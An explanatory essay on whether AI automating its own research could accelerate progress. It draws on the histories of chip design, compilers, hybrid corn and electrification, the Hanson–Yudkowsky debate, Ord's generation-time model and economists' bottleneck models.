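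As chips grew, designing them also used up much of the computing power that faster computers added. A forum post, *The Curve of Capability*, argues that designing each generation of computers in a given time takes twice as much computing power as designing the last. If the new computers are also twice as powerful, the design takes as long as before. The feedback is real in this case, since engineers would need longer to design the new chip on the old machines, but it only keeps the pace steady.

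The overall record fits this account. A blog post from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, says that computing power grew 60 per cent a year for several decades, a roughly ten-billion-fold improvement, without runaway progress. Even that steady rate required a large increase in research effort. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* reports that since 2008 transistor density has not doubled with each generation, largely because such fine patterns are hard to print. Engineers had far better computers by then than in the 1970s, but these did not prevent the slowdown.

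### AI in chip design in 2026

Chip designers have now added AI to this loop. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which supply design software, sell AI agents that carry out several design steps on their own, although the agents "all answer to older tools" (Downing, *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, 2026). Synopsys expects to make its Autopilot platform, which has seven specialised agents, generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, 2026).

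In a survey of 604 people who work on chip projects, 82.8 per cent reported using AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0 per cent called it broadly integrated, according to Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026). The survey counted older machine-learning methods as AI.

The share of chips that work the first time a factory makes them has fallen. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* puts it at 32 per cent in 2020, 24 per cent in 2022 and 14 per cent in 2024, and Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) puts it at 5 per cent in 2026. The survey's recruitment method changed between 2022 and 2024, which may partly explain the fall between those years. Siemens does not identify a cause, but points out that chips now contain more processors and embedded software and have to meet more safety and security requirements. The fall suggests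 that AI has not made checking chips easier as quickly as other changes have made it harder, though it does not show that AI makes designs worse.

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is a more direct example of the loop, because the company's AI models helped design hardware for running them. OpenAI says that it and the chip company Broadcom took nine months to get from the initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Such a chip usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. OpenAI credits the speed partly to its own models and partly to Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between hardware and software teams.

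The comparison may make the project look faster than it was, since Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from when OpenAI began hiring the team. It is also unclear how extensively the two companies used AI, according to Tom's Hardware. Even a large saving in design time would shorten only part of the cycle. Work began in mid-2024 by Shan and colleagues' dates, and OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of systems in place in 2026, with more in 2027 (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026). If AI had cut the nine months to nothing, the first systems would still have taken more than a year and a half. OpenAI did not design the chip for training, so the chip would speed up AI research mainly by making automated researchers cheaper to run.

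### Compilers and machine-learning libraries

Software doesn't need a factory, so programming tools are a closer match for AI software research. The first programmers wrote machine code, the basic instructions that a processor carries out. High-level languages let programmers write code closer to algebra or English, and a program called a compiler translated it into machine code. Programmers then used these languages to write better compilers.

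A programmer can run an optimising compiler, which makes other programs faster, on its own code. The new version might run 50 per cent faster, but it applies the same rules as the old one and so produces the same code. Running it on itself again therefore changes nothing. Somebody has to think of a better rule to get a further gain, and a faster compiler helps with that only by shortening the wait between tests.

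Machine learning has similar tools. To train a neural network, a program calculates how a small change in each of the network's internal numbers would affect its errors. Researchers often had to work out the formulas for this calculation and program them by hand for each new design. Libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, which appeared in the mid-2010s, automate this work and let researchers reuse each other's components, much as chip designers reuse blocks. Automatic search methods go further by training many variants of a network to find the best one. People still decide which variants the search may consider and how to score them, and every trial uses computing power.

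Nobody seems to have measured well how much these tools sped up AI progress before language models. Their effect is hard to isolate because companies were also spending far more on computing power and researchers as the tools spread. Chan and colleagues describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady, so the tools did not cause an obvious, continuing acceleration. Like industrial laboratories, they may still have kept progress from slowing.

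### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about what such cases imply for AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange ("foom" is their word for a sudden takeoff). Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that planned to use a set of tools to rapidly improve one another until it could more or less take over the world. He asked what would convince readers that the plan was reasonable.

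Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) proposed using computers to make people more effective at intellectual work, and he expected his team's tools to help it build better ones. In 1968 the team showed about 1,000 computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had the right idea, foresaw many of the details and led a skilled team for years, yet his group never got far ahead of the rest of the industry. Hanson thought the conditions for a takeoff could hardly have been better, so it is fair to ask why a later team should expect more.

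Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools improved the wrong part of the work. A word processor makes it easier to move text around, but not to come up with good arguments. If typing and editing make up only a tenth as much of writing as the inventor believes, an expected gain of 20 per cent becomes 2 per cent. Engelbart's team also got most of its technology from outside. A group that creates 1 per cent of the progress it uses can raise its own productivity by 50 per cent and still add only 0.5 per cent to the total.

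In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to chips. He compared a single improvement to a bond whose owner spends the interest, so that income rises once instead of compounding as it would if the interest were reinvested. To test which case chip design resembles, he asked how the pace of Moore's law would change if engineers at the chip maker Intel had computers from 1998, or sealed computers from 2018. He guessed that a doubling would take 19 months with the older computers and 17 with the newer ones, instead of 18, but admitted that he had never worked at Intel.

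One commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on hardware from 1998. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old machines together at a modest cost, although he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. Both could be largely right, because an input can be essential without being what currently limits progress. Taking computers away could cripple chip design even if better ones would hardly speed it up.

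Yudkowsky then imagined that the researchers themselves were software running on the chips they designed. Suppose that chip speed doubles after every 18 months of the researchers' own working time. The first doubling takes 18 calendar months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months and the one after that 4.5, and the whole infinite series fits into 36 months. In his notation, y is the time that the researchers experience, t is calendar time and C is a constant:

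dy/dt = e^y, so y = −ln(C − t)

which becomes infinite when t reaches C. Yudkowsky said that physics rules out this ending and that the scenario was not realistic. What interested him was how it responds to the same test. If somebody gave these researchers chips from six doublings ahead, their calendar pace would rise 64-fold. Obstacles would shrink in the same proportion. A problem that takes ten years of research would hold them up for only about two months.

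The example makes generous assumptions. It assumes that the researchers' robotic hands and sensors speed up along with their minds, as does the rest of the economy, including the factories. If making and testing each new chip still took the usual time, the terms of the series would stop shrinking once that step became the slowest. The example also assumes that the same researchers would have kept Moore's law going by working for longer, although the real industry needed more and more researchers.

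In the comments, Hanson objected that growth factors can encourage one another in a loop without causing growth to accelerate, and that the model left out items found in even the simplest standard growth models. Yudkowsky agreed that most loops would not take off and that a loop with poor enough returns would run slower than the original process. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposed that each side write down its assumed returns on investment as curves, so that people could check them against history.

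Hanson was right that a self-improving tool does not guarantee takeoff, as chips, compilers and Engelbart's tools all show. But people did the work that limited progress in all three cases, so these examples provide little evidence about a loop in which software does that work too.

### Does it matter how much of the work AI does?

Chan and colleagues rely on this difference. They acknowledge that better chips already power better chip design tools, but argue that AI would contribute far more to its own successor. As AI takes over more research tasks, each advance in software speeds up a larger share of the work. They calculate that with full automation, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would expand the automated research workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

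The idea production function makes the argument more exact. Suppose that the human staff is fixed, that the effective number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A, and that AI does a share a of the research. If the two kinds of labour combine in the way economists call Cobb–Douglas, research effort is proportional to A^a, and

growth rate of A is proportional to A^(aλ − β)

Without further automation, progress accelerates only if a, the share of research that AI does, is greater than β/λ, which is 1/r. If r is 1.5, AI has to do more than two thirds of the research. If r is 1 or less, no share is enough. The threshold is higher if the tasks left to people are bottlenecks that AI's output cannot replace.

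The two cases in Yudkowsky's essay are almost at opposite ends of this scale. In the first, he guessed that ten years of Moore's law, which makes computers about 100 times as powerful, would speed up chip progress by only about 6 per cent. If λ is 1, that implies an a of about 0.01, so r would have to be above 80 for the loop to accelerate. In the second, the researchers run on the chips they design, and a is 1. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to move from the first case towards the second.

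The opposing view is that AI will remain a tool. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University hosted in July 2025. According to the report, some observers see AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software, comparable to using modern programming languages instead of machine code, or spreadsheets instead of paper. One possible future it describes is an "expanding pie", in which AI takes over some tasks but progress keeps requiring new contributions that only people can make.

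Chip design followed this pattern. By 2003, designing a given chip took about 3 per cent of the labour it would have taken in 1990, but engineers were busy with much larger chips and with verification, which is still a problem more than twenty years later. An observer who looked only at the tasks of 1990 might have concluded that engineers had eliminated 97 per cent of the work, and predicted runaway progress. The same caution applies to AI companies' figures, such as Anthropic's report, cited by Chan and colleagues, that AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code by May 2026. That figure measures AI's share of one familiar task, whereas *a* depends on all the work that progress now requires.

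A good reply is that people had to do the new work that automation created because a place-and-route program can't learn to verify chips. An AI system as adaptable as a human researcher could take on new tasks too, so *a* would keep rising towards 1. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether AI systems will learn new kinds of research work as readily as people do.

Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether researchers at AI companies keep having to take on new types of work that are hard to automate. They doubt that this evidence would settle in advance how fast progress will be. People who expect slow progress can say that AI has so far automated only tasks that are unusually easy to describe and check, while people who expect fast progress can say that better software will soon remove each remaining obstacle.

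## How long did earlier methods take to pay off, and would AI wait as long?

Even a very good method can take decades to bring much benefit, and people who cite this history often treat several delays as one. Somebody has to turn a first demonstration into a usable version. The method then has to spread, and organisations may have to restructure around it before they gain much from it. Each of these delays happens once, at least in any one place. A feedback loop also has a generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one improved AI system to the next, and this delay recurs in every cycle.

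### Hybrid corn: slow to arrive, quick to spread

Breeders had a practical way of producing hybrid seed from 1918, when Donald Jones devised the double cross, but seed companies did not sell it on a large scale until the early 1930s. Farmers then took it up at very different times in different places. Griliches fitted an S-shaped curve, the logistic, to the share of corn land under hybrids in each state and in smaller farming districts:

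share at time t = K ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bt))

K is the ceiling at which the share levels off, b is the slope (the speed of adoption), and a sets the starting date. Hybrids go from 12 to 88 per cent of their ceiling in four years with a slope of 1, and in eight years with a slope of 0.5.

*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) sets an area's starting date as the year in which farmers planted a tenth of its corn land with hybrids. Parts of Iowa and northern Illinois reached that point in 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia didn't until after 1948. Each area needed its own hybrids, so southern farmers had to wait until the mid-1940s for good ones. A hybrid suits a particular length of growing season, which made it much easier to move east or west than north or south, and the Southeast also had its own insects and diseases.

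Seed companies first entered the areas where they expected the most profit. Jones had worked in Connecticut, but the companies started in the heart of the Corn Belt, where farmers bought the most seed. They tended to enter an area earlier if it was more densely planted with corn, with a rank correlation of 0.7, or 0.9 without the Southeast. The seed also spread north faster than south, partly because public experiment stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin began work on hybrids very early.

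Profit also explains much of the difference in slope. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 per cent more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, so farmers with better land gained more bushels per acre, and a large gain takes fewer seasons to notice. Iowa and its neighbours had the steepest curves, but even there almost no farmer planted all of his corn land with hybrids the first time he tried them. By 1959 hybrids covered close to 100 per cent of corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but their share had levelled off at 30 to 60 per cent in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where the extra yield repaid the cost of the seed only on better or irrigated land.

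Griliches conceded that he could not cleanly separate the effect of profit from the effects of wealth and schooling, because poor corn land and poor farmers tended to go together. Still, his curves are good evidence that people do not adopt new methods at a fixed speed. Farmers moved quickly where the gain was large and easy to see. It also helped that they had little to reorganise, since they could plant the new seed in the same fields with much the same equipment.

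### Electric motors: quick to arrive, slow to pay

Electricity was usable much sooner after its first demonstration. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. But in 1900 only 3 per cent of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories. The newsletter Faster, Please! takes the 1900 figures from a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David. *The Dynamo and the Computer* used electrification to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity.

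David's explanation starts with the steam-powered factory, where one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts that all ran at the same speed, so owners stacked the work on several floors around the engine. An owner who replaced the engine with a big electric motor kept the same building, belts and flow of work, and saved little. The large gains came when owners gave machines their own motors and laid out the factory as a production line. That required new buildings and new ways of hiring, training and supervising workers, which firms could only work out by experiment. Owners whose old buildings still worked had good reason to put off the change.

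American factories mostly made the change in the 1920s. David found that productivity statistics showed little benefit for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Those 40 years include the time spent building power networks and wiring towns, so they overstate how long reorganisation alone takes. The industrial research laboratory took about as long, counting from the German dye laboratories of the 1870s and 1880s to the American boom of the 1920s.

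### The productivity J-curve

While firms reorganise, their measured productivity can fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a factory with 100 workers makes 100 machines a day. For two years, ten of the workers design and test a new layout instead of making machines, and output drops to 90 a day. Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, because statisticians count the ten workers' hours but not the layout they are creating. When the ten return to production, the new layout lets the factory make 130 machines a day. Measured productivity rises by 44 per cent from its low point, which overstates the gain, because the factory is only 30 per cent more productive than when it began.

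*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) described the same process with computers. The economist Robert Solow had joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Growth in American total factor productivity had fallen from about 1.4 per cent a year between 1929 and 1966 to 0.04 per cent between 1966 and 1989. David argued that the economy was moving from one technological regime to another, which makes old equipment and skills less productive and leads firms to spend heavily on experiments, some of which fail. New products also appear faster than statisticians can learn to measure them.

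David thought a strong recovery might follow but was not guaranteed. Productivity growth did rise during the information technology boom of 1994 to 2004, which was under way when he wrote, but it fell back in the following decade. He was probably too hopeful about how long the recovery would last.

The J-curve is also too easy to invoke, because low productivity today is consistent both with a technology that is about to pay off and with one that never will. To tell the two apart, an economist needs direct evidence that firms are spending time and money on reorganisation, and that those furthest along are already gaining. Without that evidence, the J-curve is a reason not to dismiss AI because of weak productivity figures, but it gives no reason to expect strong ones.

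### AI as "normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and adoption and diffusion, in which products spread and organisations adapt to them. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so sudden progress in methods need not bring sudden economic change.

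They also argue that safety concerns slow adoption. In hospitals, courts and insurance offices, most software that makes predictions about individuals still uses simple statistical methods that are decades old. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. With self-driving cars, better software allows more driving, which provides better data for improving the software. This feedback loop took over two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous, so developers could expand each round only cautiously. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in hours.

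They also argue that people change their habits slowly, even when a product is free and immediately available. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. More recent surveys show wider but still shallow use. Baily and colleagues report that half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, and 13 per cent used it daily. The US Census Bureau found that about 17 per cent of firms used AI in March 2026. A McKinsey survey four months earlier found 88 per cent, probably because it covered mostly large corporations.

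In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the pace of social change will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They now treat a bottleneck as the start of the analysis. If AI speeds up drug discovery and clinical trials then hold up the drugs, they next ask how to make trials faster. They have also become more interested in automated AI research. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the speed of progress in methods "not directly relevant" to AI's effects on society, but the new research organisation that the three announced in the restatement plans to measure progress towards AI that improves itself.

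### What changes when the inventor is also the user

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, gives the most direct reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. They argue that the most eager users, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption, and cite a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. More importantly, they say worries about slow diffusion "lose most of their force" inside AI companies, which face little regulation, have very skilled staff and can use their latest models at once.

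Griliches's findings on hybrid corn support this. Seed companies went first to the places where they expected the most profit, and farmers there adopted fastest. An AI company automating its own research is a more extreme case than Iowa, where hybrid corn spread early. The possible gain is enormous, and the company uses the method it develops, so it has no customers to persuade. This almost eliminates the wait for a method to spread from its inventors to its users, which lasted more than a decade for hybrid corn in the South.

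The wait for reorganisation should also shrink. The work is digital, so nobody has to rebuild a factory before an AI agent can write code or start an experiment. Baily and colleagues point out that firms which were digital from their founding took up earlier kinds of AI most readily. But a company that built its procedures for a few thousand people would still have to decide which results people should check and how to divide computing power among many more agents. Narayanan and Kapoor note that much of what an organisation knows exists only in its employees' heads, and this is presumably true of AI companies too. These changes might take months or a few years, but there is no obvious reason they would take 40 years.

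Having a keen customer nearby does not by itself make a method work, so the reply does not show that the wait between a demonstration and a usable method would be shorter. An AI system that does some research tasks well is still only a demonstration of an automated researcher. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), from the newsletter that Kapoor and Narayanan named after their essay, describes a test of how far such systems can get. Their team gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Two papers are a very small sample, the reviewers knew that AI had written the work,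 and newer models may do better. But with hybrid corn, the wait for a usable method lasted more than a decade even after the main technical problem was solved.

The reply also doesn't address delays outside AI companies. If the AI Futures Project is right about the companies, AI could improve quickly while hospitals and factories change at their usual pace. Its forecasters expect that AI far more capable than people would help overcome those obstacles too, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. Such AI does not exist yet, and the histories of corn and electricity offer little evidence about whether the forecasters are right.

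### Generation time

The generation time remains even if a company adopts its own models instantly and reorganises around them perfectly. Ord showed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) that the generation time determines whether a feedback loop can reach a vertical asymptote, a date before which capability passes every finite level.

Most models of automated research leave out this delay. They treat progress as continuous, so each improvement speeds up research immediately. If research is fully automated, the idea production function then gives a curve with a vertical asymptote whenever λ is greater than β.

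Ord models the loop in steps instead. Let Aₙ be the AI system's capability after n turns of the loop, and let f(Aₙ) be the improvement that the next turn brings:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

If turn n takes a time Tₙ, then n turns take T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ. If every turn takes the same time T, at most t ÷ T turns have finished by time t. Each turn adds a finite amount, so capability is finite at all times, however large the improvements are. For example, if f(A) is A², capability becomes infinite at a finite time in the continuous model but not in the stepwise model, where it still grows far faster than an exponential. Capability also stays finite at all times if the turns get shorter but never shorter than some minimum.

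An asymptote requires infinitely many generations before some date, so the generation times have to shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Generation times of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on meet this condition because they add up to 1, but 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on don't, because their sum grows without limit. The improvements also have to add up to infinity. Ord proves that an asymptote occurs exactly when both conditions hold.

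Research may not advance in steps, since a company keeps improving its tools while a model trains. Ord also considers a continuous version, in which the current rate of progress depends on capability a time T ago. This version cannot reach an asymptote either, as long as T stays fixed.

### Three loops compared

Suppose capability starts at 1 and doubles with every turn, and the first turn takes 12 weeks. In one loop every turn takes 12 weeks, and in another each turn takes half as long as the one before. In a third, shown in the last column, the turns halve in length until they reach three weeks and then get no shorter.

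| Week | Every turn takes 12 weeks | Turns halve without limit | Turns halve down to 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 21 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 24 | 4 | infinite | 16 |
| 36 | 8 | – | 256 |
| 48 | 16 | – | 4,096 |

The turns in the middle column take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 weeks and so on, which add up to 24 weeks. The same arithmetic applies to Yudkowsky's chip designers, who ran on the chips they designed, and Ord traces it to a 1985 paper by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Capability in the middle column would still become infinite in week 24 if each turn added only 1 to it instead of doubling it. If every turn took 12 weeks, capability would still be finite after a century, even if it squared each turn.

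Nobody expects capability to become infinite, and Ord thinks companies are very unlikely to get generation times arbitrarily close to zero. The last column is therefore the most realistic of the shortening loops. Its growth accelerates while the turns get shorter, then becomes exponential until some other limit slows it down. Capability that doubles every three weeks grows about 165,000-fold in a year, compared with 20-fold if it doubles every 12 weeks. This example assumes that a three-week turn improves capability as much as a 12-week one, which may overstate the growth.

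### Training runs and what comes after them

The longest step in making a new AI model is usually pretraining, the large run in which it learns from most of its data. If this takes about three months and every improvement has to wait for a new run, the loop can repeat at most four times a year, or fewer if preparation and testing add time.

This doesn't stop progress from becoming much faster, but each run has to produce more of it. At the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues consider possible, a three-month run would have to produce about two and a half years of progress at today's rate. The finished model would also be badly out of date, because it would use methods from three months earlier.

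Companies would therefore have a strong reason to train for less time. If better software made training four times as efficient, a company could produce the same model on the same hardware in three weeks instead of 12. It could also keep the 12 weeks and train a much larger model, which would leave the generation time unchanged. Ord considers whether AI systems could keep speeding up the training of their successors, but he expects the time to reach a minimum.

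Improvements made after pretraining have much shorter loops. Companies can train a pretrained model further on particular skills, or improve its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work. Ord estimates that the loop takes seconds for redesigning a scaffold, months for pretraining, and decades for developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology. An AI agent could redesign its own scaffold thousands of times while the next model trains.

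A scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. If the first redesign adds 50 per cent of the model's original capability, the next 25 per cent, the next 12.5 per cent and so on, even infinitely many redesigns would only double that capability. In Ord's terms, the scaffold loop is fast enough but its improvements don't add up to infinity, while the pretraining loop might keep producing large improvements but cannot repeat fast enough.

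Further training of a finished model lies somewhere in between. If most future progress can come from it, three months is the wrong generation time to use, and a forecast based on pretraining runs will predict too slow a pace. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times for both stages. Capability measurements alone would not be enough. Growth of 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after could come from a loop with a fixed generation time, though many people would see a curve heading for an asymptote.

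## How much can the remaining slow steps hold back the whole?

When a company repeats its research loop more often, its progress also depends on how much each repetition produces, which depends partly on the steps that AI does not speed up. A complementary bottleneck is a step that no amount of the other steps can replace, such as clinical trials in drug discovery. Economists have modelled how much such steps limit the overall gain, with results ranging from almost no gain to several hundredfold, depending on how much of the work stays slow and whether extra fast work can partly make up for it.

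### Research as a set of tasks

The economist Benjamin Jones treats research as a collection of tasks, which can be as broad as collecting data or as narrow as running one kind of regression. People can do all of them and machines can do some. Three quantities then determine how much AI speeds up research: the share of tasks that machines do, how good machines are at those tasks for what they cost, and how badly tasks substitute for one another. The model combines the tasks into one measure of research effort, which takes the place of L in the idea production function:

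research effort = (average of r^θ across all tasks)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output of each task, and θ sets the kind of average. When θ is 1, this is the ordinary average, and when θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which gives low values more weight. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the average approaches the lowest value. Suppose a project has two tasks, each with an output of 1, and a new machine raises one output to 1,000. Research effort rises from 1 to about 500 under the ordinary average and to just under 2 under the harmonic mean, but stays at 1 if only the lowest value counts.

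### What happens when some tasks become free

Jones assumes that a laboratory divides a fixed budget optimally among its tasks. In the simplest case, machines and people cost the same at first, so each task takes an equal share of the budget, and AI then makes some tasks free.

If tasks cannot substitute for each other at all, the laboratory needs the same amount of each. When half of the tasks become free, it can spend twice as much on each of the others, so research goes twice as fast. When 80 per cent become free, it can spend five times as much on each of the rest, and research goes five times as fast. The whole gain comes from spending the freed budget on the remaining tasks, so a laboratory that had to hand the savings back, or could find nobody else to hire, would gain nothing.

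With θ at −1, the laboratory benefits a second time, because doing the free tasks in unlimited quantity partly makes up for the scarcity of the others. For example, a team with unlimited free data analysis can get more out of each experiment. In the formula, the free tasks contribute zero to the average of 1/r. If half of the tasks are free, this doubles research effort, and doubling the spending on each remaining task doubles it again, for a fourfold increase. If 80 per cent are free, each factor is 5 and the increase is 25-fold.

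| Share of tasks that become free | No substitution | θ = −1 | θ = −1, but money cannot speed up the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

The last column matters for steps that have to run one after another. Consider a ten-week project with five steps of two weeks each. If four steps become instantaneous, the project takes two weeks and goes five times as fast. To go 25 times as fast, the team would have to use the savings to finish the last step in under three days. That may be possible if the step is paperwork that more people can share. It is much harder if cells have to grow or a training run has to last for months. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a program that cannot be sped up limits how fast the whole program can run.

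The table also shows why forecasters should care about the last few tasks. Going from 90 to 99 per cent automation raises the possible gain at least tenfold.

### How strong are the bottlenecks in research?

Jones's own examples more realistically assume that a third of research spending already goes on things other than labour. With θ at −1, making every existing machine infinitely good would speed up research by a factor of only 2.25. If AI could do only half of what those machines do, because the rest requires things like microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings, the factor would be 1.44.

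Having machines take over more of the human tasks helps far more. If infinitely capable machines also took over a quarter of what people now do, research would go 4 times as fast, and with 90 per cent it would go 225 times as fast. However capable AI is, it has to take over about half of the human tasks to speed up research tenfold. Reaching that speed requires machines about 100 times as productive as today's if AI takes over 60 per cent of the tasks, and about 10 times as productive if it takes over 80 per cent. In this model, what Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would speed up research less than tenfold if more than half of the human work had to happen outside the datacentre.

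How far these figures apply depends on θ. A 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimates were all below zero, with a median of about −1. But the study compared teams of different people rather than laboratories with different machines, so it is indirect evidence about AI.

Jones also points out that inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Charles Jones (2026) makes the same point in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. These examples are good evidence that extreme improvement in a narrow set of tasks does little for overall progress. But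 somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert, and we can't infer from these examples what happens when a machine learns to make that choice too.

The model estimates only the initial gains, before research gets harder. It also holds wages and machine prices fixed, which would be a poor assumption if every laboratory tried to buy the same scarce equipment at once. Faster research in one field may not speed up progress overall, because the economy depends on many fields and the slow ones may hold back the rest. Still, a modest gain could matter a great deal over time. Jones calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, roughly the 1.44-fold case, would make living standards about 50 times as high after 150 years.

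### Weak links in the American economy

In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. They circulated several drafts before the National Bureau of Economic Research issued the paper in November 2026, and the estimates changed between versions.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily tasks can replace one another. At zero, they cannot replace each other. At any value below 1, even an unlimited supply of some tasks leaves total output limited by the others. Benjamin Jones's θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti assume 0.3 in their March 2026 draft, which makes bottlenecks stronger.

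One reason they give is the share of income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent of output in the private business sector during the boom of the late 1990s, then fell to about 3.0 per cent, even though computing power grew enormously. We would expect this if computers are useful but other things limit output. Such limits also restrict the gains from improving one product. In slides for a talk in May 2026, Charles Jones calculated that unlimited free software would make Americans only about 2 per cent richer, because software makes up about 2 per cent of the economy.

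To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti divide the growth of total factor productivity into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (growth of machine productivity − growth of worker productivity)

The baseline covers improvements in workers and everything else that makes the economy more efficient. In the private business sector, productivity grew by 1.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023, and capital received about 35 per cent of income. Jones and Tonetti put the baseline at about −0.1 per cent a year, so the second part has to supply 1.3 points. Dividing that by capital's share implies that machines improved about 3.7 points a year faster than people. They found a gap of at least 3 points in every sector they studied.

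In this framework, a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The benefit comes later, because the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti therefore find that the switches themselves contributed nothing to productivity growth. But they also find that if machines had been confined to the tasks they did in 1950, and had still improved just as fast, 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. Productivity would have grown by about 0.16 per cent a year instead of 1.2.

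The 87 per cent figure is the most useful result here for judging research methods, because it suggests that reaching new tasks has mattered far more than getting better at old ones. But the figure is uncertain, because no official statistics record which tasks machines have taken over. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches and summarises sources, to estimate this, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". They also assume that firms automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first, at least on average. Their January draft, which used a slightly different definition, put the gap between machines and people at 5 points or more. In February, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, credited automation with around half of past growth.

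### How slowly could growth explode?

Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research as well as production, so that new ideas and automation each lead to more of the other. They run one version of the model in which AI continues the historical pattern of automation and another in which the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has.

In the May slides, growth in the first scenario rises from 2.0 to 3.0 per cent a year over several decades. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that output would be only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and that an explosion in growth might not be detectable until after 2100. In the fast scenario, growth reaches 13.0 per cent. In the March draft, income in this scenario becomes infinite around 2060. As with Roodman's curve, this means only that the model stops applying before then. Both scenarios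 include the feedback, but growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

The pace depends heavily on how quickly machines take over people's remaining tasks. The March figures imply that machines take over about 1.7 per cent of them each year. At that rate, people would still be doing about two thirds of their current tasks after 25 years. At 10 per cent a year, they would be doing about 8 per cent.

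Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes this assumption. He dates the 13 per cent to 2040 and expects growth of at least 30 per cent by then. He argues that AI systems crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when what they learned on one task began to help with others, and that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show it. He also expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030. Once people are no longer the weak links, how badly machines substitute for them has little effect on growth.

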